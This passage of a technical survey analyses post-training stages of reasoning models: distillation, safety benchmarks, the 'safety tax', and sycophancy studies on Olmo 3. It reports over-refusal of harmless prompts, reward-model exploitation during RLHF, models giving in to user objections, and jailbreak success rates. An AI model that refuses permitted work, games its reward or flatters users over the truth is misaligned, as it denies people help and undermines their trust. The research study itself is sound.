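| MiMo-V2-Flash | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |
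| Nemotron 3 Ultra | IFBench | 78.4 | 83.0 | 81.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | OmniScience, avoiding made-up answers | 46.3 | 87.0 | 78.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | BrowseComp | 31.0 | 51.0 | 44.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | HLE (expert questions) | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 |

The students came close to their teachers in many areas. Ultra closed about 72% of the gap on IFBench and 80% on OmniScience, where its teacher had learned to decline questions it was unsure about. Ultra beat its specialist teacher on a test of command-line tasks, 54.0 to 50.0. NVIDIA suggests that what Ultra learned from the office-work teacher helped.

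Xiaomi claims that its method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain, but its own table contradicts this. On BrowseComp, the student closed less than a third of the gap to its teacher. In creative writing, the teacher was an earlier version of the student, so distillation should have kept the score steady, but it fell by 3.9 points. The drop may have come from training on the other domains or from the outcome rewards that Xiaomi adds to the teachers' grades by default, and the report doesn't separate the two. This stage is meant to stop one skill from damaging another, but a loss in writing alongside gains in mathematics and code looks much like the original problem.

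These scores mostly show that skills can pass from specialists to a student, and are much weaker evidence that distillation can repair damage. Xiaomi's student did not go through the specialists' RL, so that training had not damaged it. Of the 11 benchmarks NVIDIA lists for Ultra, only one fell between SFT and the end of mixed RL, by 0.6 points, so distillation had almost nothing to restore. NVIDIA's table also has no test of open-ended chat such as Arena-Hard, so it doesn't show how much of the RLHF teacher's skill reached the student.

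### Why some skills don't transfer

Ultra closed only 17% of the gap on HLE, which NVIDIA attributes to the distillation method. The science teacher had gained much of its advantage from extra training on solutions by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the student had no such training. A teacher can only grade what the student writes, so it can't reinforce a correct line of reasoning that the student never attempts.

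To reduce this problem, NVIDIA first fine-tuned the student briefly on examples from the teachers' training data. With this warm-up, Ultra scored 44.4 on BrowseComp after distillation, compared with 33.0 without it. On GDPval, a set of office tasks, the scores were 46.7 and 35.3. The difference on HLE was 0.4 points. NVIDIA doesn't report how the student did after the warm-up alone, so the fine-tuning itself may account for part of the improvement.

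A repair should be easier than this in one respect, because an old checkpoint and its successor share most of their training, and the successor will often still show the lost behaviour some of the time. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, the damaged model still passed 79% of the instruction tests, which gave the teacher plenty of good responses to reinforce. If a later stage has removed a behaviour entirely, a developer would probably need some SFT first to get the student to produce it some of the time.

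### What happens when teachers disagree?

A chat teacher may continue with a full, friendly explanation where an instruction-following teacher would stop at the word limit. If both graded the same response with equal weight, the student would learn a compromise. Suppose that, at the limit, the chat teacher gives a 90% chance of writing another sentence and the other teacher gives 10%. The student would minimise its total divergence from the two teachers by giving a 50% chance, so it would break the limit about half the time.

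Developers mostly avoid this by assigning each prompt one teacher, based on the dataset it came from. In NVIDIA's public recipe for Ultra, the RLHF teacher grades the student's responses to preference prompts, both with and without thinking, while a single reasoning teacher covers code, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. But users' requests don't keep to these categories. A request for a patient explanation of a proof in under 100 words needs the skills of three teachers, and none of them has graded the student on the combination.

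Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested combinations like this on models based on Qwen3. In one experiment, the student learned programming from one teacher and work with long documents from another. It improved on all three tests of the separate skills, but on programming tasks with very long inputs it did about as well as before distillation and worse than either teacher. Across three such pairings, scores on the combined tasks were 18–24% below those of the best teacher. The pairings didn't include chat or instruction following, so it remains open whether friendliness and strict word limits combine any better.

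When no specialist suits a prompt, developers use an earlier copy of the student as an anchor. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that in MiMo-V2.5, a frozen copy of the student grades it on prompts where the other teachers would push it toward unfamiliar outputs. In Nemotron 3.5 Super, which also handles images and video, an alignment teacher has a 30% share, three vision and video specialists have 20% each, and the anchor has 10% (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). An anchor can at best keep a skill at the level it had when the copy was made, and MiMo-V2-Flash's creative writing score shows that even this doesn't always happen.

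### The student learns the faults too

Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because the student can score well only by behaving as the teacher would. This protects against flaws in the grading but not against flaws in the teacher. NVIDIA found that larger models increasingly exploited the reward model during RLHF, and that substantial failures remained even when reward models reasoned before scoring, so it built a larger reward model for Ultra's chat teacher. If such a teacher still learns a trick, such as padding its answers, the student would score well by copying it. With separate teachers, the developer can at least examine each one and reject it before distillation starts.

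Distillation can pass a teacher's habits to a student without rewarding them. In *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), the open-source AI group LMSYS distilled a short-reasoning version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B into the base student. The student's reasoning became shorter and its performance held up, without any task reward. Shorter reasoning was the goal here, but the same objective could also transfer unwanted habits.

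Wang and colleagues measured how much of a teacher's damage passes to its student. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B by RL on three sets of mathematics problems, then distilled each copy into a fresh Qwen3-8B. On the easier mathematics tests, the students reached 97% of their teachers' scores. On harder competition tests, RL had lowered the teachers' scores by 11.4 points on average, and distillation lowered the students' scores by 8.6 points, about three quarters as much.

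The 11.4-point figure needs some caution because Wang and colleagues sorted the tests by how the teachers did on them. They put a test in the harder group if any teacher's score fell to 97% or less of the original model's, so the teachers' losses in that group are partly a result of the sorting.

Inheritance from the teacher can't fully explain the loss either. When Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the student still lost 3.0 points on the competition tests, even though the teacher was better at them than the student. The training problems seem to have been too narrow. A student trained only on school mathematics gets no feedback on competition problems, so its performance there can drift even under a good teacher.

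Combining a strong teacher with broader training data removed the loss in these experiments. Compared with plain distillation, holding the student to the original model's behaviour during distillation raised scores on five of eight outside tests but slightly lowered them on the trained ones. A developer who distils to recover instruction following should therefore include prompts for everything else the model needs to keep, and test skills that no teacher was assigned to.

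## Do these stages make reasoning models safer?

A safety stage can change how often a model refuses harmful requests, how much harmful material it writes in its chain of thought, and how often it refuses harmless requests. These don't necessarily improve together. A model might refuse to help forge a prescription but spell out the method in its chain of thought, or decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the request contains the word "kill".

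### How safe is the finished R1?

DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk, from discrimination to drug trafficking, and translated them into English, which made 1,120 questions in all. GPT-4o sorted each model's responses into safe, unsafe and refused. DeepSeek then repeated the test with adversarial versions of the questions, written to get past a model's safeguards. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these results:

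| Model | Unsafe | Refused | Unsafe, adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% |

Risk control is a separate system that DeepSeek runs around its own chat service. When a conversation contains a term from a list of sensitive words, DeepSeek-V3 checks the conversation against 11 safety standards, and the service can withdraw the response. Anyone who downloads and runs R1 gets it without this protection, so the first row is the relevant one for an open-weight model.

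Without risk control, R1 gave more unsafe answers than V3, even though they share a base model and R1's last RL stage included a reward model for safety. The gap was widest on questions about illegal activity (28.9% for R1, 17.3% for V3) and harm to people (32.5% and 17.5%). With risk control, R1's unsafe rate on illegal activity was 6.6%, and only this result fits DeepSeek's claim that R1 does exceptionally well in that category.

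DeepSeek rates R1's safety as moderate, comparable to that of GPT-4o from May 2024. A test in 50 languages supports this rating, since R1 scored 74.2% and GPT-4o 75.2%. The test gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. The adversarial test doesn't support the rating, however, because R1's unsafe rate was almost three times GPT-4o's. Risk control reduced R1's unsafe rate to 4.3%, but largely by refusing 87.3% of the questions.

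R1 scored between 94 and 98 on five of the six public safety benchmarks that DeepSeek reports. The exception was HarmBench, where R1 without risk control scored 35.0 and V3 scored 67.0. DeepSeek attributes the low score to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics, which R1 tends to fulfil. Reproducing lyrics is a much less serious failure than giving instructions for a weapon, but DeepSeek doesn't break the score down, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from such requests.

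These results don't show how much R1's safety training helped, because DeepSeek's safety report has no scores for R1-Zero, Dev1, Dev2 or Dev3. Dev3 may have been much less safe than R1, in which case the final stage helped a great deal, or it may have been about as safe, in which case the stage helped little. The comparison with V3 doesn't settle this, because V3 had different fine-tuning data and different RL.

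*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) independently tested R1 and its six distilled versions, which learned from the same SFT examples as Dev3 but never trained on the safety reward. On StrongReject, a set of plainly harmful requests, R1 gave unsafe responses 15.3% of the time, while the best distilled model, which has 70 billion parameters, did so 44.7% of the time. Jiang and colleagues point to model size as the reason, because the smaller distilled models did worse still, but R1's safety training could explain the gap between R1 and the 70B model just as well. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, R1 had no advantage, with 37.2% unsafe responses against 32.8% for the 70B model. If the safety reward helped, it seems to have helped mostly with direct requests, which is also what DeepSeek's own adversarial test suggests.

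### Harmful content in the chain of thought

DeepSeek scored R1 on HarmBench with its chain of thought visible and with it hidden. Without risk control, hiding the chain of thought raised the score from 35.0 to 58.0, so more than a third of R1's failures came from the chain of thought rather than the answer.

Jiang and colleagues found the same thing by judging the two parts separately. These figures pool the responses of R1 and its distilled versions:

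| Chain of thought | Answer | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

On StrongReject, about 35% of the safe answers followed an unsafe chain of thought, which supports DeepSeek's decision to give its safety reward model the whole response. The table mixes R1 with models trained without that reward, so it can't be used to measure how well the decision worked. The safety labels are also imperfect, because they come from Llama-Guard, an automatic classifier that matched human judgements 88.2% of the time.

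Jiang and colleagues also made the models skip thinking by starting each response with an empty thinking section, as a developer can do with Qwen3. This made the models safer without further training. Forcing very short or very long thinking also helped, but less. It seems the models could already refuse these requests but often failed to do so after a chain of thought of ordinary length. Skipping the thinking isn't much of a remedy for a reasoning model, since it also removes the model's advantage on hard problems.

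### Did safety training make R1 refuse ordinary questions?

DeepSeek originally said that refusals had kept R1 from scoring over 70 on Chinese SimpleQA. R1's score fell from 66.9 at the Dev3 checkpoint to 63.7 after the final RL stage, the only one with a safety reward.

The drop in score from Dev3 to R1 fits that explanation but is only half as large as the explanation implies. To score above 70 without safety training, R1 would have had to gain more than three points over Dev3 in a stage that wasn't meant to teach it facts. R1-Zero, which had no safety training, scored 66.4. Dev3 may already have been refusing some questions, because part of its fine-tuning data came from V3. Counting refusals at each checkpoint would show whether it was, but DeepSeek gives only the scores, and the matching passage in the later version of the paper omits the explanation.

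XSTest, one of the public benchmarks DeepSeek used, includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. R1 scored 95.3 on it, but that number reflects both unsafe answers and needless refusals, so models with different mixes of the two could get the same score.

### What do other developers disclose?

NVIDIA built safety into its reward models for Nemotron 3, and Xiaomi used a safety teacher to train MiMo-V2-Flash. Qwen doesn't list harmlessness among the aims of Qwen3's general RL. Z.ai and Moonshot describe their general training for GLM-5 and Kimi K2 mainly in terms of good answers.

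Qwen, Amazon and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade team report scores from before and after each stage, but these cover chat, instruction following, tool use and reasoning, not safety. Amazon ran RLHF on Rufus-Air partly to make the model less likely to write something harmful. Its scores can show that RLHF improved the model's creative writing, but not whether it reduced harmful output.

Jiang and colleagues independently tested some older models. Kimi k1.5 gave unsafe responses to 23.6% of the StrongReject requests and 53.6% of the WildJailbreak prompts, and it may do worse without the filters in Moonshot's service. They also tested two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been through conventional post-training. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview gave unsafe responses to 2.9% of the StrongReject requests, and NovaSky's Sky-T1 to 48.6%. Both started from the same model, so learning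 to reason can evidently ruin a model's refusals but doesn't always do so.

### What does safety training cost?

Several research groups have taken finished reasoning models and fine-tuned them on a small set of safety examples. This gives the before-and-after comparison that developers' reports lack. The groups also measured what happened to the models' reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the "safety tax" as any fall in reasoning performance compared with the same model before safety training:

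Δ = reasoning score after − reasoning score before

If Δ is negative, its size is the safety tax. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) coined the term after finding a large one. Qwen-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the paper's test questions. Three reasoning models made from it had rates between 29.5% and 60.4%, so there was lost safety to restore.

The main experiments use three sets of examples:

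- DirectRefusal, by Huang and colleagues, pairs each harmful question with the same kind of brief thought and a flat refusal.
- SafeChain has long chains of thought, written by the 70B distilled version of R1. The full set has 40,000 examples, but Huang and colleagues used 1,000 of them.
- STAR-1 has chains of thought in which R1 applies a written safety policy to the request. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, started with about 41,000 harmful requests, had GPT-4o score the responses on three criteria, and kept only those with full marks on all three. That left 2,368, which they cut to 1,000 while preserving a mixture of topics and sources.

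Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, later repeated the training with two of these sets on another model, s1.1-7B. Every run below used 1,000 examples and five passes through them:

| Experiment | Model | Examples | Unsafe answers | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 60.4% → 0.8% | 63.4 → 32.5 |
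| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 60.4% → 30.8% | 63.4 → 56.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DirectRefusal | 50.7% → 6.3% | 55.6 → 40.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SafeChain | 50.7% → 42.1% | 55.6 → 54.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | STAR-1 | 54.6% → 6.7% | 60.4 → 57.4 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | STAR-1 | 61.7% → 1.6% | 57.8 → 40.7 |
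| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 61.7% → 0.5% | 57.8 → 18.5 |

The groups used different tests, so the rows are comparable only within an experiment. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the reasoning score is GPQA alone. Even so, the results vary widely. Jiang and colleagues report that SafeChain preserves reasoning, but Huang and colleagues dispute this. Wang and colleagues report an average loss of 1.1% from STAR-1 across five models, while Xie and colleagues measured a 17-point loss with the same examples.

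### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the answer is probably the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the 1 × 10⁻⁵ that Wang and colleagues used. Five passes at the higher rate can move the parameters far from the values that let the model solve mathematics problems, and training on safety examples does nothing to move them back.

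The models also differ in how much reasoning training they received. DeepSeek's distilled models learned from about 800,000 examples, whereas the s1.1 models learned to reason from roughly 1,000, so training on another 1,000 examples of a different kind could easily overwrite much of what the s1.1 models had learned. But R1-Distill-Qwen-32B still lost 15 points on GPQA after training on DirectRefusal, so even a large amount of earlier training protects reasoning only partly.

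The form of the examples clearly matters, since Huang and colleagues changed nothing else between their runs on each model. DirectRefusal teaches a model to think briefly and stop, which is bad practice for competition mathematics, while SafeChain teaches it to keep thinking at length. With SafeChain, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost just one point in reasoning, or two questions out of 198, perhaps because a closely related model had written the examples, but it also became only slightly safer. Huang and colleagues concluded from results like this that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable. The STAR-1 results with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B are hard to reconcile with that, because the model's rate of unsafe answers fell by almost 48 points while its reasoning score fell by three.

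Xie and colleagues think safety training damages reasoning mainly because the training text reads unlike the model's own. In their method, the model rewrites each safety example in its own words before training on it, which is similar to Qwen's use of self-generated solutions during thinking-mode fusion. With rewritten DirectRefusal examples, the reasoning score was 48.7 instead of 18.5. With rewritten STAR-1 examples, it was 44.1 instead of 40.7. Unfamiliar wording may therefore explain much of the damage from DirectRefusal, but rewriting recovered only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1, so something else also lowered that score.

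One of their smaller experiments again suggests that the size of the updates affects how much reasoning ability is lost. They trained s1.1-7B on rewritten examples again, but adjusted only a small set of added parameters and used the lower learning rate. Unsafe answers fell from 61.7% to 1.3%, and the reasoning score rose slightly, from 57.8 to 59.2. The matching run with the original examples can't serve as a control because its safety scores are identical to the untouched model's, and it apparently learned nothing. Nobody has yet varied the learning rate alone on one model with one set of examples, although this would take little compute.

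Some of the apparent loss of reasoning ability may instead be refusal of harmless questions. After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 81.4% to 10.2%. Its responses shared little wording with the original model's, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the trained models repeating stock safety phrases. If they're right, the model was refusing some of the problems, which would be a serious fault in a product but a different one from losing the ability to solve them.

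### The tax in needless refusals

Xie and colleagues also ran their models on XSTest and reported how often each one avoided a needless refusal. The original s1.1-7B never refused needlessly:

| Training examples | About 1,000 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 49.8% | 51.8% |
| STAR-1 | 49.2% | 30.2% |
| R1-ACT | 81.2% | 43.8% |

Refusing half of the harmless prompts is a lot, and neither the unsafe rate nor the mathematics score measures it. The full version of R1-ACT did much better because its examples include harmless requests and the model learns to state whether a request is harmful before deciding what to do. Most of that advantage disappeared with the 10 examples drawn from it, which were all harmful requests.

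Ten examples were enough to cut unsafe answers from 61.7% to between 2% and 12%, depending on the set. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can already identify dangerous requests and need only a prompt to act on that knowledge. This agrees with what Jiang and colleagues saw when they switched thinking off. But given the XSTest scores, the model may instead have mostly learned to refuse anything that sounds alarming.

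The safety tests also do a poor job of distinguishing caution from judgement. R1-ACT reduced the unsafe rate to 1.6% on three tests, but on a fourth, BeaverTails, a classifier still flagged 40.0% of the model's answers as harmful. DirectRefusal reduced that figure to 1.2%. *Safety Tax* also uses BeaverTails for its harm scores, and its example of a harmful question is a request for a Spanish swear word. On a test like this, a model that refuses nearly everything scores as much safer than one that answers such questions.

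### Newer methods

Most of the methods from 2026 try to get refusals while disturbing the model less. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a model towards refusing, then trains it on the safety reasoning it writes, so the examples are in the model's own style. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changes the order of steps in the chain of thought, again with SFT on 1,000 examples. They argue that the structure of the reasoning itself leads models to comply with harmful requests.

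*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) moves the decision even earlier by training the model's internal representations to encode, before any thinking begins, whether a request is safe. All three papers report a better balance between safety and reasoning than earlier methods.

*SAVeR²* comes closest to what developers do. It starts with a short round of SFT on safety reasoning, picks training examples of moderate difficulty, and then runs RL with several verifiable rewards. By contrast, every model in the table of safety-tax experiments got both its reasoning and its safety training through SFT. DeepSeek used RL for both in R1 and kept reasoning problems in the final stage, where the AIME score rose by 1.7 points. If safety training made R1 worse, the decline appears on Chinese SimpleQA and not in mathematics.

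## How good is the evidence that a given stage repairs a given fault?

Developers usually justify a stage by pointing to a score that was low before it and higher afterwards. The higher score shows that the stage repaired a fault only if the model had the fault when the stage began, nothing else could have raised the score, and the test measures the fault itself. Published results for reasoning models rarely meet all three conditions.

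### Why a higher score isn't enough

A stage usually changes several things at once. In R1's final stage, DeepSeek changed the prompts, the rewards and the amount of training together, so we can't tell how much of the rise in AlpacaEval scores came from practising on everyday prompts and how much from the reward models. A control run could have used the same prompts with a much cruder reward, such as one point for any complete answer in the right language.

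Amazon's results for Rufus-Air have a different gap. Chang and colleagues report each checkpoint's scores mostly on the skills its stage targets, so side effects on other skills can go unnoticed. On MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversation, the model scored 55.8 after instruction-following RL and 65.8 once training was complete. Amazon's table of results by stage has no MultiChallenge scores for the four stages in between, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 10-point gain. A stage's name isn't a reliable guide to what it improves, either. Reasoning RL raised GPQA by 5.3 points but lowered AIME 2025 by 2.8 and AIME 2026 by 2.6, a little less than one problem each.

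Some reported gains are also smaller than the difference between two scores reported for the same model. Amazon reports that RLHF changed Rufus-Air's IFBench score by 0.7 points, but the finished model scores 80.7 in Amazon's RLHF results and 76.9 in its main results. That 3.8-point gap may reflect different test settings.

The most direct way to check whether a stage repairs a fault is to test the model without that stage, but few developers report doing this. Qwen did not test a model that had skipped thinking-mode fusion, and DeepSeek did not test a version of R1 without its second SFT. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, does describe such a test, in which the developers ran the same RL from the checkpoint after SFT and from the one after preference training.

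Some papers compare a model with one it wasn't trained from, rather than comparing the same model before and after a stage. *DeepSeek-R1* reports "substantial improvements in instruction-following" in Dev1 over R1-Zero, but Dev1 wasn't trained from R1-Zero's parameters, so it had none of R1-Zero's faults to repair.

In-house tests add another doubt. Qwen3-32B's gain in tool use, for example, was far larger on Qwen's own test than on a public one.

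### R1's reward model and Arena-Hard

A more specific problem with the gains from R1's final stage is that DeepSeek used the same judging instructions in training and testing. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the training pairs for the helpfulness reward model using Arena-Hard's judging prompt. DeepSeek then tested the result on Arena-Hard, where the score rose by almost 17 points.

The known overlap between R1's training and Arena-Hard is in the judging prompt, not the questions. Arena-Hard also used a different judge, a version of GPT-4, so fitting V3's preferences alone would not have been enough. R1's score rose even more on AlpacaEval, which has its own judging prompt, than on Arena-Hard. The shared prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

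The overlap weakens Arena-Hard as independent evidence that people would prefer R1's answers. For example, the prompt tells the judge to look for missing information. If this makes judge models overvalue long lists of extra points, the reward model will learn to favour such lists, R1 will learn to write them, and Arena-Hard will score them too highly as well. DeepSeek could measure the effect by relabelling the same pairs with different instructions, repeating the training and checking how much of the Arena-Hard gain remains.

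AlpacaEval can't fully resolve the doubt because its judge is also a language model, and judge models may share biases. The best-known bias is a preference for longer answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 and DeepSeek's preference data both control for length, but not for headings, flattering phrases or a confident tone.

Using human judges doesn't remove every bias of this kind. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that both people and preference models often prefer well-written sycophantic responses, which flatter users or agree with them even when the users are wrong.

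IFEval is better evidence than the judge-scored benchmarks because a program checks the responses, so an appealing style doesn't raise the score. During the final stage, R1 closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score on IFEval and about two thirds of it on each judge-scored benchmark. The tests measure different abilities, so the difference isn't an estimate of judge bias. But the IFEval result supports only the claim that R1 got better at following explicit instructions.

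### Do full pipelines make fewer factual errors?

Researchers outside the companies have tested some of these claims on released models. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on two tests of factual recall, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. They sorted the models by whether their developers had used SFT and RL, RL alone or SFT alone. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

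| Training | Reasoning model | Compared with | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RL | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| SFT and RL | Qwen3-32B, thinking | Qwen3-32B, non-thinking | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| SFT and RL | GLM-4-Z1-32B | Base model | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Base model | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| RL only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Base model | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
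| SFT only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Base model | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| SFT only | Qwen3-14B | Base model | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that a cold start followed by reasoning RL generally reduces hallucination, while either stage alone increases it. But R1 and Qwen3-32B also went through general alignment stages, which could explain some of the difference. The first two rows also don't compare a model before and after training. V3 and R1 were trained from the same base model, and Qwen3-32B has the same parameters in both modes, so its row shows the effect of thinking rather than training.

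DeepSeek's own scores also conflict with the conclusion about RL. R1-Zero had no SFT, yet it scored about 10 points higher than its base model on SimpleQA. R1's SimpleQA score rose in both of its RL stages, by 10.4 and 5.2 points. Size may partly explain the conflict, since R1-Zero has about 20 times as many parameters as the largest RL-only model in the study.

A low score on these tests doesn't always mean that the model said something false, because a missing answer also counts as wrong. DeepMath-Zero, another RL-only model, sometimes repeated the same sentence until it reached its length limit. Yao and colleagues found repeated flawed reasoning in 17.8% of its failures on SimpleQA and a mismatch between reasoning and answer in 4.6%, compared with 5.6% and 1.0% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. A later alignment stage might correct many such failures without teaching the model any new facts.

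Yao and colleagues also argue that partial pipelines erase the model's internal information about uncertainty. Their evidence is the accuracy of a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states. But nine of the ten probe accuracies in their table are identical to the same models' TriviaQA scores, which suggests a copying error.

They trained no models and call for better-controlled studies. Later work hasn't settled the question. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes the effect of complete pipelines as still under debate. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about things that don't exist, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in others. The reasoning models were more likely to abstain when asked whether something existed, but did much worse on other types of question, such as those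 asking what a made-up term means.

### Does reasoning training make models less obedient?

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained their own models in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. A response passes the strict version of the test only if it follows every instruction.

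They trained four Qwen2.5 base models in several ways, using about 18,000 solutions from QwQ-32B for SFT. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version | Followed every instruction | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.0% | 13.6 |
| SFT | 7.9% | 23.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 7.6% | 32.8 |
| RL only | 10.5% | 28.4 |
| RL only, with a format reward | 14.5% | 24.8 |

This comparison is much better evidence than most stage scores because every version started from the same model. SFT halved the pass rate, and the RL that followed barely changed it. Adding a reward of just 0.1 for using the thinking tags reversed most of the decline caused by RL alone, although the model gained less in mathematics.

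Fu and colleagues see a general trade-off between reasoning and obedience, but a large drop occurred in only one of the four models. The other three started at about 10% and lost at most about two points, or nine problems out of 420.

In another experiment, they ran RL on a small distilled R1 model and changed only the maximum length of its responses. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the model followed every instruction 19.0% of the time and averaged 28.7 in mathematics. With a limit of 8,000, the figures were 14.3% and 39.8. The length limit can therefore change both scores even when the data and the reward stay the same.

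None of these experiments included a general alignment stage, so they show how reasoning training can cause a fault but not whether a later stage repairs it. Fu and colleagues' tests of 23 released models offer some indirect evidence:

- Qwen3-14B had the highest pass rate, 50.7%, although Qwen made it by distillation and didn't put it through general RL.
- Qwen3-32B did go through general RL and passed 43.8%.
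- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had no RL at all and passed 42.6%.

General RL raised Qwen3-32B's IFEval score by 6.6 points, but the improvement may not carry over well to instructions attached to hard problems.

The fault may also have a simpler remedy. When Fu and colleagues repeated the instructions at the end of Qwen3-32B's chain of thought, its pass rate rose to 59.3%, but its mathematics accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could evidently follow many of the instructions it had ignored. Fu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of thought puts too much text between the instruction and the answer.

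### What Olmo 3's checkpoints add

The Allen Institute publishes Olmo 3's training data and its checkpoints from each stage, so outsiders can run tests that the developer didn't. The Instruct and Think versions go through SFT, then preference training with DPO, then RL. The RL-Zero versions go straight from the base model to RL. Because preference training comes before the final RL stage, these checkpoints can't directly show whether preference training repairs damage from reasoning RL.

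Public checkpoints also don't solve the problem that several things change at once between stages. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes this point about the older Olmo 2, and describes comparisons between its stages as observational.

They do fill one gap in developers' reports, safety scores from before and after each stage. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives these rates of unsafe answers for Olmo 3 7B on two tests:

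| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, finished | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, finished | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement was in place after SFT. DPO then made both versions less safe, and RL reversed some of that on SORRY-Bench. Comparing only the base with the finished models would hide that Instruct was safest after SFT. The Think version's higher rates don't prove that reasoning made it less safe, because the two versions were trained on different data.

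### Which stage makes a model give in to the user?

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) went beyond comparing checkpoints. For the comparison, they gave Olmo 3's Instruct checkpoints 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, then objected to the answers in 11 different ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same after RL.

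On these scores alone, preference training looks like the cause. Blank and colleagues then repeated the DPO stage with different data. In almost half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written the preferred response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, the rejected response. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training only on these pairs produced a rate of 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's responses were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

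The two runs used the same algorithm and the same responses, so the direction of the preferences caused the difference. Blank and colleagues found no example in the data of a model wrongly backing down. The habit seems to have passed to Olmo 3 through many small differences between the two models' ordinary answers. In Tülu 3, whose pairs came from a broader pool of models, the original DPO stage slightly lowered the rate. The conclusion that preference training causes sycophancy is therefore too broad, as is the claim that it repairs tone.

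Yang and colleagues reached a different conclusion using three other tests on Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. In every comparison, the SFT checkpoint already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score measured after preference training. On the test most like Blank and colleagues', Olmo 3's score rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% during preference training. That test uses a series of increasingly forceful objections, and the SFT model may already give in to them so often that preference training has less room to make it worse.

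On another of the tests, which measures agreement with the user's opinions, DPO raised Olmo 3's score by 2.2 points and RL with verifiable rewards raised it by 11.7. Developers are unlikely to look for the cause of flattery in a reward for correct answers, but testing only the preference stage would have missed most of this rise.

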